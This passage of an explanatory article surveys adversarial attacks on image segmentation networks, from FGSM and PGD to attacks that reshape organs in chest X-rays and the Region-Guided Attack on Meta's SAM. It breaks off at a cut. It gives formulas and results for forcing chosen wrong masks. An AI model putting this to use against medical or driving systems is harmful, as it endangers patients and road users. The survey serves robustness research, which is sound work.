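# Adversarial attacks on image segmentation that change the size and boundaries of segments

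## What does it mean to attack the size or boundary of a segment?

Image segmentation divides an image into regions of pixels that belong together, such as the pixels of one car, tumour or stretch of road. A segmentation model, now nearly always a neural network, takes an image and returns one or more masks, each marking which pixels lie inside a given region. Driving and medical imaging software uses masks to determine where an object ends and how much of the image it fills.

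An adversarial attack makes small changes to an image that a person would hardly notice but that are computed to cause a model to make errors. Attacks on segmentation usually target the labels of pixels, for example to make the model label a person as road. Other attacks target the extent of segments, making the model return a segment that is too small or too large, split into pieces, merged with its neighbour or in the wrong place.

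### Kinds of segmentation

In semantic segmentation, the model gives every pixel a class label from a fixed list. With M classes, it produces M scores per pixel and assigns the class with the highest score. Two cars that overlap in the image are therefore labeled as a single "car" region. Instance segmentation gives each object its own mask.

Promptable segmentation does without the fixed list. The user points at something, with a click or a box, and the model returns the mask of whatever lies there. Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything*, introduced this task together with a model for it, Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), and a training set of 1.1 billion masks on 11 million photographs. SAM has three parts:

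- The *image encoder* is a large vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and relates each patch to the others. It turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, and it runs only once per image. It comes in three sizes, which give the versions SAM-B, SAM-L and SAM-H.
- The *prompt encoder* turns clicks, boxes or rough masks into vectors of the same kind.
- The *mask decoder* is small and fast. It combines the features with the prompt and computes, for each location in the image, the probability that the location belongs to the object. The pixels above a threshold form the mask.

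A click is often ambiguous, since a user who clicks on a shirt may want the shirt or the person wearing it. SAM can therefore return three masks for one click, typically a whole, a part and a subpart, and it estimates the quality of each. To segment an entire image without a user, Mintun and colleagues prompted SAM with a grid of 32 by 32 points, kept the confident and stable masks, and removed duplicates. This left about 100 masks per image on average.

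None of these masks has a class label. The annotators who helped build the training set marked objects they could name, but the project did not collect the names. Mintun and colleagues list as a limitation that they know of no simple prompts that would make SAM perform semantic segmentation. *Region-guided attack on the segment anything model*, by Liu, Shen and Zhao, presents the attack central to this subject, the Region-Guided Attack, which is built around SAM's own first segmentation of an image. The method attacks segmentation in the wider sense, because SAM's output gives only the extent of a region and contains no label that could be wrong.

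Later versions of SAM partly bring names back. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) lets the user type a short noun phrase and returns masks of all matching objects, whereas a click or box in SAM and SAM 2 selects a single object. Meta's *SAM 3.1* adds joint tracking of several objects.

### How an attacker computes the perturbation

Write *x* for the image and *δ* for the perturbation, so that the model receives *x* + *δ*. To keep the change faint, the attacker accepts a bound *ε* on every colour value of every pixel:

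$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

A common bound is 8/255. Image files usually store a colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attack within this bound can raise or lower each value by up to 8, about 3% of the range.

The attacker then uses the tool that trained the network in the first place. Training computes the gradient of a loss *L*, a number that grows with the model's error, with respect to the network's weights, and changes the weights so that the loss falls. The attacker leaves the weights alone, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels and changes the pixels so that the loss rises. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues published for image classifiers in 2015, does this in one step:

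$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's output and *y* is the correct answer. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient value, so each colour value moves up or down by the full *ε*.

Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of length *α*. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, write it for segmentation as

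$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^{t}} L(f(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big)$$

The procedure starts from the image plus random noise within the bound. After each step, the clipping function pulls back any value that has moved more than *ε* from the original. Liu and colleagues, for example, take 40 steps of 2/255 under a bound of 8/255. Without clipping, a pixel that moved in the same direction at every step would end up 80/255 from its original value, ten times the bound. Taking many steps helps because the gradient is reliable only near the current image, and the attacker recomputes it at each step.

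An attacker who wants a particular wrong segmentation measures the loss against that target and reverses the sign of the steps so that they reduce the loss. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Fischer, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) did this with street scenes. The target was the network's own prediction on the unaltered image, with each "person" pixel given the class of its nearest non-person neighbour and all other pixels left unchanged. With a bound of about 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, the network lost over 85% of the person pixels and kept over 97% of the background. The network was modest even then, with an IoU (a measure of overlap, defined below) of 55.5% before any attack. Still, the experiment showed early on that an attacker can remove one kind of region and leave the rest of the map almost unchanged.

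All these formulas require a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full access to the model and can compute gradients through it. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and usually relies on transfer, which means computing the perturbation on a model that is open to inspection and applying it to another. Meta released SAM under an open licence, so white-box access to SAM is a realistic assumption, and transfer matters mainly for systems that use a different or modified model. Gu and colleagues recall that in early studies, perturbations against segmentation models transferred poorly between network architectures and between image scales, and that some saw this as natural robustness until later work improved the transfer.

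### Wrong labels and wrong regions

Gu and colleagues describe the attacker's usual aim as misleading the classification of all pixels at once, and they measure progress by the share of misclassified pixels. Plain PGD is inefficient at this because pixels that are already misclassified contribute a large loss and dominate the gradient, although the attacker has nothing more to gain from them. Their variant, SegPGD, weights the loss from correctly classified pixels by 1 − *λ* and the loss from misclassified pixels by *λ*, which rises from zero towards one half over the course of the attack. Keeping *λ* at zero throughout works badly because misclassified pixels then return to the correct class. The procedure does not take into account where in the image the errors fall.

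Such attacks are very effective. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) tested 76 semantic segmentation models with PGD, SegPGD and a third related attack. At a bound of 8/255, almost all of the models failed so completely that the results were useless for comparing them. Liu and colleagues justify their own method partly by saying that FGSM and PGD are often ineffective in segmentation because they spread changes over the whole image and ignore object boundaries. That claim is hard to maintain for white-box attacks on semantic segmentation. The case for a different approach is stronger with SAM, where the attacker has no labels to flip, may not know which prompt the user will give, and often wants the perturbation to work on other models too.

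An attack on extent still works through the predictions for single pixels. In the notation of SAM's three parts, with *f* for the image encoder, *h* for the prompt encoder, *g* for the mask decoder and *P* for the prompt, the general aim that Liu and colleagues describe amounts to

$$\delta = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{IoU}\Big(g\big(f(x+\delta), h(P)\big),\; g\big(f(x), h(P)\big)\Big)$$

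In words, the attacker looks for the faint perturbation that leaves the least overlap between SAM's mask before the attack and its mask afterwards. Overlap is a count of pixels after thresholding and has no useful gradient, so in practice the attacker works on a smooth substitute, such as the pixel probabilities or the encoder's features. To shrink a region, for example, the perturbation has to push the foreground probability below the threshold in a band just inside the outline while the interior stays above it. The difference from an attack on labels thus lies in the pattern of pixel errors that the attacker seeks. The possible patterns are:

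- **Shrinking:** the mask loses a band of pixels along its edge. Image processing calls this erosion.
- **Enlarging:** the mask gains such a band, which is dilation.
- **Splitting:** one true region comes back as several (over-segmentation).
- **Merging:** several true regions come back as one (under-segmentation).
- **Displacing:** the mask keeps its shape and moves.
- **Removing:** the model returns no mask for the region, or one that hardly touches it.

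Whether a pattern counts as an error depends on the task. If a semantic segmentation model is scored by class, a car in four pieces is correct as long as every piece is labeled "car". When SAM is given a single click, splitting looks like SAM returning a part instead of the whole, which it also does without an attack. When Mintun and colleagues tested SAM on photographs of people, the masks from one click had a mean overlap of about 55% with the annotated person, compared with about 90% after three clicks. They attributed such low single-click scores to ambiguity. Any claim that an attack has split regions should therefore be reported with the clean result from the same prompts.

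### Measuring a region of the wrong extent

Let *G* be the correct mask, *P* now the predicted one, and |·| the number of pixels. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the two masks divided by the area they cover together. The Dice coefficient, common in medical imaging, divides twice the overlap by the sum of the two areas:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|G \cap P|}{|G \cup P|} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,|G \cap P|}{|G| + |P|} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{IoU}}{1 + \mathrm{IoU}}$$

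As the last expression shows, Dice can be calculated from IoU. For a single mask, it gives a higher number but no further information, so it misses whatever IoU misses.

The main one is the boundary of large objects. Cheng, Girshick and colleagues (2021), in *Boundary IoU*, point out that when an object grows, its interior pixels increase with the square of its size and its outline pixels only in proportion to it, so that a correct interior swamps a poor outline. They propose to apply the same ratio to a band along the edge:

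$$\mathrm{Boundary\ IoU} = \frac{|B_d(G) \cap B_d(P)|}{|B_d(G) \cup B_d(P)|}$$

Here *B<sub>d</sub>*(*G*) is the set of pixels of *G* within a distance *d* of its outline, and *B<sub>d</sub>*(*P*) is the same band of *P*. Cheng and colleagues set *d* to 2% of the image diagonal, about 15 pixels in the images they used. This measure can miss errors farther than *d* inside the outline, so they recommend taking the smaller of IoU and Boundary IoU.

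The Hausdorff distance measures pixels of length instead of area. For each point on one outline, take the distance to the nearest point on the other outline; do the same in the other direction; the largest of all these distances is the result:

$$d_H(G,P) = \max\Big\{ \max_{a \in \partial G}\min_{b \in \partial P}\|a-b\|,\; \max_{b \in \partial P}\min_{a \in \partial G}\|a-b\| \Big\}$$

Because the Hausdorff distance is a maximum, it measures the worst deviation, not how much of the outline deviates. A single stray pixel can determine its value. This is a practical problem with SAM. "Segment Anything" reports that the model sometimes adds small disconnected specks to a mask. Users of the measure often replace the maximum with the 95th percentile to reduce the effect of such outliers.

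Simple shapes make the differences concrete. The values below follow from geometry alone, with *d* = 15 pixels and with Hausdorff distances between outlines.

| Error | IoU | Dice | Boundary IoU | Hausdorff distance (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc of radius 50, shrunk by 5 pixels all round | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Disc of radius 10, shrunk by 5 pixels all round | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 5 |
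| Disc of radius 50, enlarged by 5 pixels all round | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Disc of radius 50, displaced by 5 pixels | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 5 |
| Square of side 100, split in four; one quarter against the whole | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 71 |
| Two adjacent squares of side 100, merged; the result against one of them | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 100 |
| Disc of radius 50 with a central hole of radius 35 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 15 |
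| Disc of radius 50 plus one stray pixel, 100 pixels from its edge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Region removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

If a disc of radius *r* shrinks by *t* pixels all round, its IoU with the original disc is (1 − *t*/*r*)². Moving the outline inward by five pixels therefore reduces the IoU to 0.81 for a disc with a radius of 50 pixels, but to 0.25 for one with a radius of 10. The Hausdorff distance is 5 pixels in both cases. Boundary IoU narrows the gap between the two scores by lowering the larger disc's score.

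Differences between human annotators have the same effect. Cheng and colleagues compare two independent outlines of a fridge and two of a wing with less than a hundredth of the fridge's area. The annotators disagree by similar distances on both objects, but the IoU between their masks is 0.97 for the fridge and 0.81 for the wing (0.87 and 0.81 in Boundary IoU). Annotator disagreement also sets a minimum for a successful boundary attack. An older study that Cheng and colleagues cite found that two people's outlines of the same object seldom differ by more than 1% of the image diagonal, so an attack that moves an edge by less than that changes the outline no more than switching annotators could.

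The square shows a different weakness. Each quarter has an IoU of 0.25 with the original, the same as the shrunken small disc, even though every edge of the square is still in place and the only error is two extra cuts through the middle. Combined, the four quarters have an IoU of 1.

The scores researchers use to report attacks share these properties. Liu and colleagues use the mean IoU over all masks (mIoU) and two attack success rates, ASR@50 and ASR@10, which are the shares of masks whose IoU is at most 50% and at most 10%. Under ASR@50, a five-pixel shrinkage counts as a success on the small disc but not on the large one. These scores also weight every mask equally, whatever its area, so slight movements of the edges can yield a high success rate in an image with many small segments. SAM finds small objects less reliably than large ones even without an attack. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*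 reports mIoU, class accuracy and pixel accuracy, notes that the three correlate strongly, and includes no boundary measure.

A fall in IoU also doesn't identify the type of error. The disc of radius 50 has an IoU of 0.81 after shrinking by 5 pixels, growing by about 5.6 or sliding sideways by about 8.3. Distinguishing such errors requires two simpler measures alongside IoU. One is the ratio of predicted area to true area, which is 0.81 for the shrunken disc, 1.23 for the enlarged one and 1 for the displaced one. The other is the number of predicted segments that fall within each true segment. Without these measures, a low mIoU could result from an attack that resized the regions as intended or from one that destroyed them.

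## Can an attacker make a model return a region of a chosen size and shape?

To control the size and shape of a region, an attacker has to specify a complete wrong segmentation, called the target mask, and then find a single perturbation that makes the model assign every pixel its target class, whereas an attacker who only wants the model to fail can accept any wrong class for any pixel. Each output pixel depends on a wide patch of the image, and the patches of neighbouring pixels overlap, so a change that moves one pixel towards its target class may move another away. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) argued in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* that this probably gives the attacker less freedom than in image classification, where only one label has to change.

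An attacker can have a lot of control over the region a model returns. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers made networks return the layout of a different street, pedestrians who were not there, and a human heart shaped like the heart on a playing card.

### Targets built from the model's own prediction

An attacker with white-box access can see the segmentation a model returns for an image but usually doesn't know the correct one. Fischer and colleagues therefore made their target, the street without its people, from the model's original output. Reaching this target changes the extent of other segments, since the road or wall beside each person has to grow to fill the gap. In a second experiment, they confined the noise to the person pixels. At larger noise bounds, this still hid most of those pixels, and it disturbed the background less.

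Metzen and colleagues, the same four researchers, reused this target for the harder task of computing a universal perturbation, one fixed noise pattern that an attacker can add to any image without first running the model on it. They averaged the gradient over up to 2,975 training images from Cityscapes, a standard collection of annotated street scenes, and tested the pattern on other images.

They took two precautions against pixels competing with each other. A standard loss keeps rewarding the attacker for making a pixel more confident even when it already has the target class, and that reward can outweigh the gradient from pixels that are still wrong. They therefore set the loss of a pixel to zero once the model predicted its target class with a confidence above 0.75. They also weighted the pixels to remove against the pixels to keep:

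$$L = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\omega \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{remove}} \ell_i \;+\; (1-\omega)\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{keep}} \ell_i\Big)$$

Here *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* is the loss of pixel *i* against the target, and *N* is the number of pixels. Pedestrians fill a small part of a street scene, so without the weight the attack mostly protected the background. It hid 41% of the pedestrian pixels and preserved 96% of the rest. With *ω* at 0.9999, it hid 92% and preserved 86%. Perturbations computed separately for each image did both almost perfectly, so this trade-off comes mainly from using one pattern for every image.

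For their other target, Metzen and colleagues picked the annotated segmentation of one arbitrary street and looked for noise that would make the network return it for every photograph. With the noise bounded at 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, the network gave 91% of the pixels in unseen images the class specified by the target. A bound of 2 gave 61%, and a bound of 20 gave 96%. The noise resembled the target scene, with horizontal and vertical edges where the target had buildings and fences, but a person looking at the altered photograph still sees the original street.

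### Swapped, added and displaced objects

A different line of work began with labels. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, introduced Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which pairs each class in an image with a wrong class and minimises

$$L = \sum_{i} \Big[ f_{l_i}(x, i) - f_{l'_i}(x, i) \Big]$$

where *f<sub>c</sub>*(*x*, *i*) is the score of class *c* at pixel *i*, *l<sub>i</sub>* the correct class and *l′<sub>i</sub>* the wrong one. At each step only pixels that the network still classifies correctly contribute to the gradient. On one of the networks they tested, mIoU fell from 65.5% to 4.1%.

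In its ordinary form, DAG gives an attacker little control over a region's size and shape. It assigns the same wrong class to all pixels of a given class, so the assigned labels mostly rename regions and keep their outlines. It also drops a pixel from the sum it optimises as soon as the pixel is misclassified, even if the pixel hasn't reached the assigned class. Xie and colleagues did use DAG to make the network return a chosen arrangement of airplane, bus and background regions for two demonstration images, one a photograph and the other unrecognisable to people. They did not measure how closely the output matched the chosen arrangement.

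Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021), in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, wanted wrong segmentations that a human monitor would not notice. They trained a second network, a generator, to turn each street image into a perturbation of at most 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, and set it three tasks:

- *Removing* people. Each person pixel receives the class that the model rated second most likely, which is quicker to compute than a search for the nearest neighbour.
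- *Adding* people. The target contains a person mask from an outside source.
- *Displacing* people. The target deletes the real people and puts a fake mask somewhere else, so the silhouette need not be the same.

They scored each task by the share of targeted pixels that changed as planned and the share of other pixels that kept their class. On Cityscapes, these rates were 75% and 91% for removing, 91% and 93% for adding, and 68% and 89% for displacing. Adding also scored higher than removing on the two other street datasets, though by only two percentage points on one.

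The generator in these tests was about 4% of the size of the network it attacked. A generator nearly twice as large as the network it attacked removed over 96% of the targeted pixels, so much of the shortfall in removal came from the generator's small size. The high scores for leaving other pixels unchanged are less impressive than they look, because where people cover a few per cent of the image, changing 9% of the other pixels can affect more pixels than the people occupy. Chen and colleagues also did not compare the outline of an added person with the mask they had asked for.

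### The Adaptive Segmentation Mask Attack

In *Impact of Adversarial Examples on Deep Learning Models for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) measured an attack's success by how closely the output matched the target mask. They chose this measure because DAG's outputs look broken and would make a doctor suspect tampering, whereas a plausible outline in the wrong place could go unnoticed.

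Their Adaptive Segmentation Mask Attack (ASMA) looks for the smallest perturbation *P* that makes the prediction equal to the target mask *Y<sup>A</sup>* everywhere:

$$\min_{P} \|P\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \arg\max_c\, g(X+P)_c = Y^A, \qquad X+P \in [0,1]$$

The norm ‖*P*‖₂ is the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes. It limits the total change and sets no separate limit for a single pixel. The attack approaches this goal in steps:

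1. Run the network on the current image *X<sub>n</sub>* and record the predicted class *Y<sub>n,i</sub>* of every pixel *i*.
2. Select the pixels whose predicted class differs from the target.
3. Add up the scores that the network gives the target class at those pixels, and compute the gradient of the sum with respect to the image:

$$P_n = \nabla_{X}\sum_i g(X_n)_{i,\,Y^A_i}\cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\,Y_{n,i} \neq Y^A_i\,\big]$$

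4. Move the image along this gradient, *X<sub>n+1</sub>* = *X<sub>n</sub>* + *α<sub>n</sub>P<sub>n</sub>*, and start again.

The indicator 𝟙[·] is 1 for a pixel that does not yet have its target class and 0 for one that does. A simpler version, the static mask, omits the indicator and sums over all pixels in every step. Most of a medical image is background in both the first prediction and the target, so with a static mask most of the gradient comes from pixels that need no change. The adaptive mask uses only the pixels that still need to change. It reselects them at every step, so a pixel that loses its target class re-enters the sum. SegPGD reduces the weight of misclassified pixels for a similar reason, whereas ASMA excludes a pixel only when it has the target class.

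Dropping pixels has a side effect. As the prediction approaches the target, fewer pixels contribute, the gradient shrinks and the attack can stall. ASMA therefore lets the step size grow with the overlap reached so far:

$$\alpha_n = \beta \cdot \mathrm{IoU}(Y^A, Y_n) + \tau$$

With the largest setting that Ozbulak and colleagues tried, the multiplier rises about a hundredfold between no overlap and full overlap.

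They attacked two U-Nets, a type of network common in medical segmentation. One outlined the optic disc in eye photographs for glaucoma diagnosis, and the other outlined skin lesions. For each of 1,000 attacks, they picked the target mask at random from the masks of other patients' images.

| Version | Optic disc: IoU with target | Optic disc: size of change (L₂) | Skin lesion: IoU with target | Skin lesion: size of change (L₂) |
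|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static mask | 47% | 4.60 | 43% | 11.76 |
| Adaptive mask | 94% | 2.82 | 89% | 4.11 |
| Adaptive mask and growing step (ASMA) | 97% | 2.47 | 89% | 3.88 |

The adaptive mask accounts for nearly all of the gain. Pixel accuracy would have hidden the problem that this mask solves, because most pixels in the optic disc images are background and the static version already placed 94% of all pixels correctly.

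The experiment gives only limited evidence that an attacker can choose a region's shape freely. Every target was a real mask of the same kind of object, and optic discs look much alike, so the attack mainly had to move and rescale a familiar shape. The attack also changed some pixels a lot, although the change over the whole image was small. The most altered pixel changed by an average of 0.17 of the full range in the eye images and 0.16 in the skin images, which is more than 40 steps out of 255. The common bound of 8/255 would rule out changes this large.

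### Heart symbols in chest X-rays

In *Adversarial Heart Attack*, Bortsova, Dubost and colleagues (2021) removed both limits by keeping the change to each pixel within a fixed bound and choosing targets that no patient's anatomy could produce.

They used a public set of Japanese chest X-rays, reduced to 512 by 512 pixels, in which annotators had outlined both lungs, both clavicles (collarbones) and the heart. They trained the network they attacked, which was similar to a U-Net, on 100 images and used 20 others for the tests. Each output pixel depended on a patch of 184 by 184 input pixels, about a third of the image's width and height.

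The attack was PGD with 100 steps. Its loss was the negative IoU between the prediction and the target, averaged over the five structures. Bortsova and colleagues built the target by replacing the outline of the heart with a heart symbol at the same centre of mass and keeping the annotated outlines of the other four structures. Those four had to be in the target because optimising only the heart damaged the segmentations of the lungs and clavicles. The results hardly changed when the researchers built the target from the network's own prediction, which an attacker without annotations could do. The one-step FGSM attack failed to impose any target shape.

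Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so a noise level of 0.04 is 2% of the range. The table shows how closely the predicted heart matched the symbol when the attacker had full access to the network.

| Noise level | Same level on the 0–255 scale | IoU with small symbol | IoU with large symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 88.0% | 66.7% |
| 0.02 | 2.6 | 96.9% | 83.2% |
| 0.04 | 5.1 | 97.8% | 95.2% |
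| 0.08 | 10.2 | 98.4% | 98.7% |
| 0.16 | 20.4 | 98.6% | 99.1% |

On clean images, the same network's heart masks had an IoU of 87.3% with the annotated hearts, so at noise levels of 0.04 and above it drew either symbol more accurately than it had drawn the real heart. The other organs' IoU with their annotations also rose, from 91.0% on clean images to over 99%, because the attack's target included those annotations and the attack therefore corrected the network's ordinary mistakes.

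The shape of the mask depended on noise well outside it. The heart stayed intact when the noise was limited to the part of the image that affects the model's output for the heart's pixels, but limiting the noise to a box around the heart ruined the shape. Noise on a pedestrian alone had been enough to hide the pedestrian, but drawing a precise outline seems to require control over the surroundings too.

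### Enlarged and reduced organs

In their last experiments, Bortsova and colleagues resized one organ by factors from 0.4 to 1.8 while keeping its natural shape. The attacker had full access to the network, and the noise level stayed at 0.04, the lowest at which the symbol attacks had worked very well. The figures are IoU with the resized target in per cent, except in the first row, which gives the IoU with the annotation when there is no attack.

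| Size factor | Heart | Left clavicle | Right clavicle | Left lung | Right lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image, no attack | 87.3 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 95.0 | 95.4 |
| 0.4 | 97.5 | 90.8 | 92.2 | 91.9 | 95.5 |
| 0.6 | 98.3 | 93.8 | 95.4 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| 0.8 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 95.7 | 97.9 |
| 1.2 | 99.4 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 95.4 | 96.3 |
| 1.4 | 99.1 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 89.9 | 91.7 |
| 1.6 | 97.1 | 95.1 | 94.5 | 83.5 | 87.1 |
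| 1.8 | 95.1 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 78.3 | 83.4 |

The attack succeeded for every organ when the target size changed by 20% in either direction. For hearts and clavicles, the predicted masks followed the target over the whole range, with scores above those on clean images even at the extremes. The attack reached an IoU of 95% for a heart enlarged by a factor of 1.8. If the factor applies to length, that target covers more than three times the heart's original area, and an unchanged mask would have an IoU of only about 31% with it. Some of the decline for the clavicles at 0.4 may occur because a small error lowers IoU more for a small mask than for a large one.

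The lungs were hard to enlarge. At factors of 1.4 and above, the masks for both lungs matched their targets less closely than the masks produced without an attack matched the annotations, and at 1.8 the left lung scored only 78%. The masks often did not extend into the lower corners of the image, which show air outside the body, into the area around the neck and above the shoulders, or into the space between the lungs. Enlarged heart masks also sometimes stopped short where the target reached into a lung. With the large heart symbol, the network sometimes labelled the part over a lung as background.

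Bortsova and colleagues attribute these failures to the content of the image. Enlarging a mask means making the network include pixels with a brightness and texture that the organ never has, and this was hardest far from the organ's original edge. Shrinking a mask only requires making the network drop pixels. Bortsova and colleagues conclude that extreme resizing was difficult for the lungs in both directions, but the table shows difficulty with shrinking only for the left lung. The right lung never fell below its clean score, and they do not discuss the difference.

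Attacks on the clavicles failed in another way. In a frontal X-ray the clavicles cross the upper part of the lungs, so the lung mask normally borders the clavicle mask. When the target shrank a clavicle, it assigned the strip between the smaller clavicle and the lung to the background, but the network labeled the strip as lung. This happened to some degree in most of the test images. When the target shrank a lung drastically, small patches of lung also remained around the clavicle on that side. Bortsova and colleagues infer that the network had learned which structures lie next to each other, and that noise at this level did not override what it had learned. They contrast this with the heart, whose anatomical shape the noise changed so easily that the network had probably never learned it.

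The loss function may have contributed. It averages the IoU of the five structures, and a thin strip of extra lung barely changes the IoU of something as large as a lung. The researchers report a mean IoU of at least 98.9% for the organs that were meant to stay unchanged, even though the lungs were visibly wrong beside most shrunken clavicles. Repairing the strip would have improved the loss very little, which can explain why the error remained but not why the strip so regularly became lung. A learned neighbourhood is still the better explanation for that.

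### Attacks through a substitute network

All the successful attacks on heart, clavicle and lung segmentation required the weights of the target network. To test an attack without those weights (a black-box attack), Bortsova and colleagues trained a second network and computed the noise on that one. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the two networks had the same architecture and training procedure and shared 77 of their 100 training images.

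Noise meant only to damage the segmentation transferred weakly to a model the attacker couldn't fully access. The mean IoU with the annotations fell from 90.3% to 74.7% at a noise level of 0.04 and to 12.7% at 0.16. With full access, a noise level of 0.02 brought it close to zero.

The heart symbols did not transfer. At noise levels up to 0.04, the predicted hearts had an IoU of 34% to 37% with the small symbol and about 43% with the large one. The real heart overlaps the two symbols by roughly the same amounts, so the attack had no effect. At 0.16, the noise destroyed the masks, and the predicted heart matched neither the symbol nor the organ. One side effect did transfer, as the small-symbol attack at 0.04 moved the lungs and clavicles towards their annotated outlines and raised their IoU from 91.0% to 94.5%. Noise from the substitute network could apparently shift an outline slightly towards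 a more accurate position but could not give the heart a new shape. The researchers did not try the resizing attacks in this setting.

Metzen and colleagues had also found that noise could damage another network's segmentation without producing the one they chose. When they applied their fixed-street noise to PSPNet, which has a different design, its IoU with the correct segmentation fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, but its IoU with the street they wanted was only 9.5%. Xie and colleagues found that noise usually did little damage to networks with a different architecture. Noise from a network built on AlexNet, an early image classifier, lowered the mIoU of a network built on the deeper VGG only from 65.5% to 64.8%.

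Chen and colleagues, by contrast, report that their attack transferred between models. Their generators, trained against one street-scene network, scored 83% to 97% against another with a different backbone. Both networks belonged to the DeepLabV3+ family and were trained on the same dataset, which makes transfer easier. The paper also gives a single "overall success" figure for each pair, without separating changed pixels from preserved ones. If the figure includes the preserved pixels, it would be high even for noise that changed very little. Ozbulak and colleagues mention that their examples transferred to other models but publish no numbers.

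Bortsova and colleagues conclude that a hospital whose model weights stay secret faces limited risk from targeted attacks. Their results support this for plain PGD, the method they tested, but they name more advanced transfer methods that might do better. The conclusion also doesn't apply to models whose weights anyone can download.

### How much freedom does this leave?

An attacker with full access to the model can give a region almost any shape. Under attack, a network trained only on real hearts returned a heart symbol, with a notch and a point. The attacker can also choose the region's size within wide limits, as long as it shrinks or grows over tissue that resembles its own.

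It is less clear whether the content of the image sets a hard limit. Attacks on street-scene networks produced targets that contradicted the content almost everywhere, such as the complete layout of a different street, and Chen and colleagues found it easier to add people to places without any than to remove real ones. Those attacks used a noise bound of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, about twice that in the resizing experiments. The chest X-ray results also suggest that the amount of noise matters, since doubling it from 0.04 raised the IoU with the large heart symbol from 95.2% to 98.7% and reduced the gaps over the lungs. Nobody has reported results for the enlarged lungs at a higher noise level, so the empty corners show only that faint noise failed to fill them in 100 steps, on one type of network and 20 images.

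These networks are old, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the resizing experiments on newer ones. Tests on more recent medical networks mostly measure how much attacks degrade the segmentation. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (2024) measures how far scores fall for networks with transformer and other modern designs. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2026) reports an attack that lowered the mean Dice score from 0.76 to 0.47. The masks missed parts of the nodule and included healthy tissue, so the attack distorted the region without controlling its size. *SegTrans* (2025), a transfer attack on semantic segmentation, also aims to degrade the output.

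The closest recent work, *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), uses dilated and eroded masks as targets, but its purpose is to find alternative models whose disagreement indicates how uncertain a boundary is. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) classifies attacks that tamper with a model's training by whether they erase, invent or relabel objects, and has no category for changes of size. *Attack-SAM* (2023) tried to make SAM return arbitrary masks, but the results included small stray patches outside the intended area. *Black-box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)* (2023) took its target masks from other images.

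## How does the Region-Guided Attack turn an initial segmentation into a guide?

The Region-Guided Attack starts with the masks that SAM returns for the unaltered photograph. It enlarges the small regions, cuts up the large ones and fills the resulting patches with random colours. Liu and colleagues call this picture a Region-Guided Map, or guidance map. The attack then perturbs the photograph to bring the features that SAM's image encoder computes for it closer to those of the map. The attacks on street scenes and chest X-rays also used a deliberately wrong segmentation, but they compared it with the network's output pixel by pixel and changed the image until the two matched.

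SAM's decoder uses the same features for every click or box, so an attacker who distorts them can damage the masks for many prompts without knowing which one the user will give.

Lu, Yang and Wang (2024) had already used the idea of imitating another image's features in *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation*, where they computed a deformed version of the photograph and used it as the target. They found that attacks on features transferred better between models when the attack had a target than when it only pushed the features away from the original. The Region-Guided Attack differs mainly in that it gets its target from SAM's own segmentation of the same photograph.

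The attack has six steps:

1. Run SAM once on the photograph and collect all its masks.
2. Build the guidance map from the masks.
3. Compute the encoder's features for the photograph and for the map.
4. Add random noise within the perturbation bound to a copy of the photograph.
5. Shift, rotate and rescale this copy slightly, compute its features, and change its pixels by one small step according to the gradient of a loss. Repeat this 40 times, with a new random transformation each time.
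6. Subtract the original photograph from the result to obtain the perturbation.

### From masks to coloured patches

Liu and colleagues describe the first step as a single call to SAM that returns a set of masks. They don't name the mode, but it is presumably the automatic one, which uses a grid of points instead of a user's clicks. The attack keeps these masks fixed and never runs SAM's decoder again, so it cannot adjust if the perturbation has already split one region and left another untouched. The Adaptive Segmentation Mask Attack, by contrast, checks the network's output at every step and reselects its pixels.

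What happens to a region depends only on its area. For an image of width *w* and height *h*, the attack computes

$$\text{grid size} = \lfloor \min(w, h) \times \gamma \rfloor$$

where *γ* is 0.1 by default and the brackets mean rounding down. A region is small if its area is at most the square of the grid size, and large otherwise. On a square image, the default puts the limit at about 1% of the image.

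The map *c* starts out black. For each small region, with mask *M<sub>j</sub>*, the attack dilates the mask *n* times, picks a random colour *R*₁ and paints the enlarged region:

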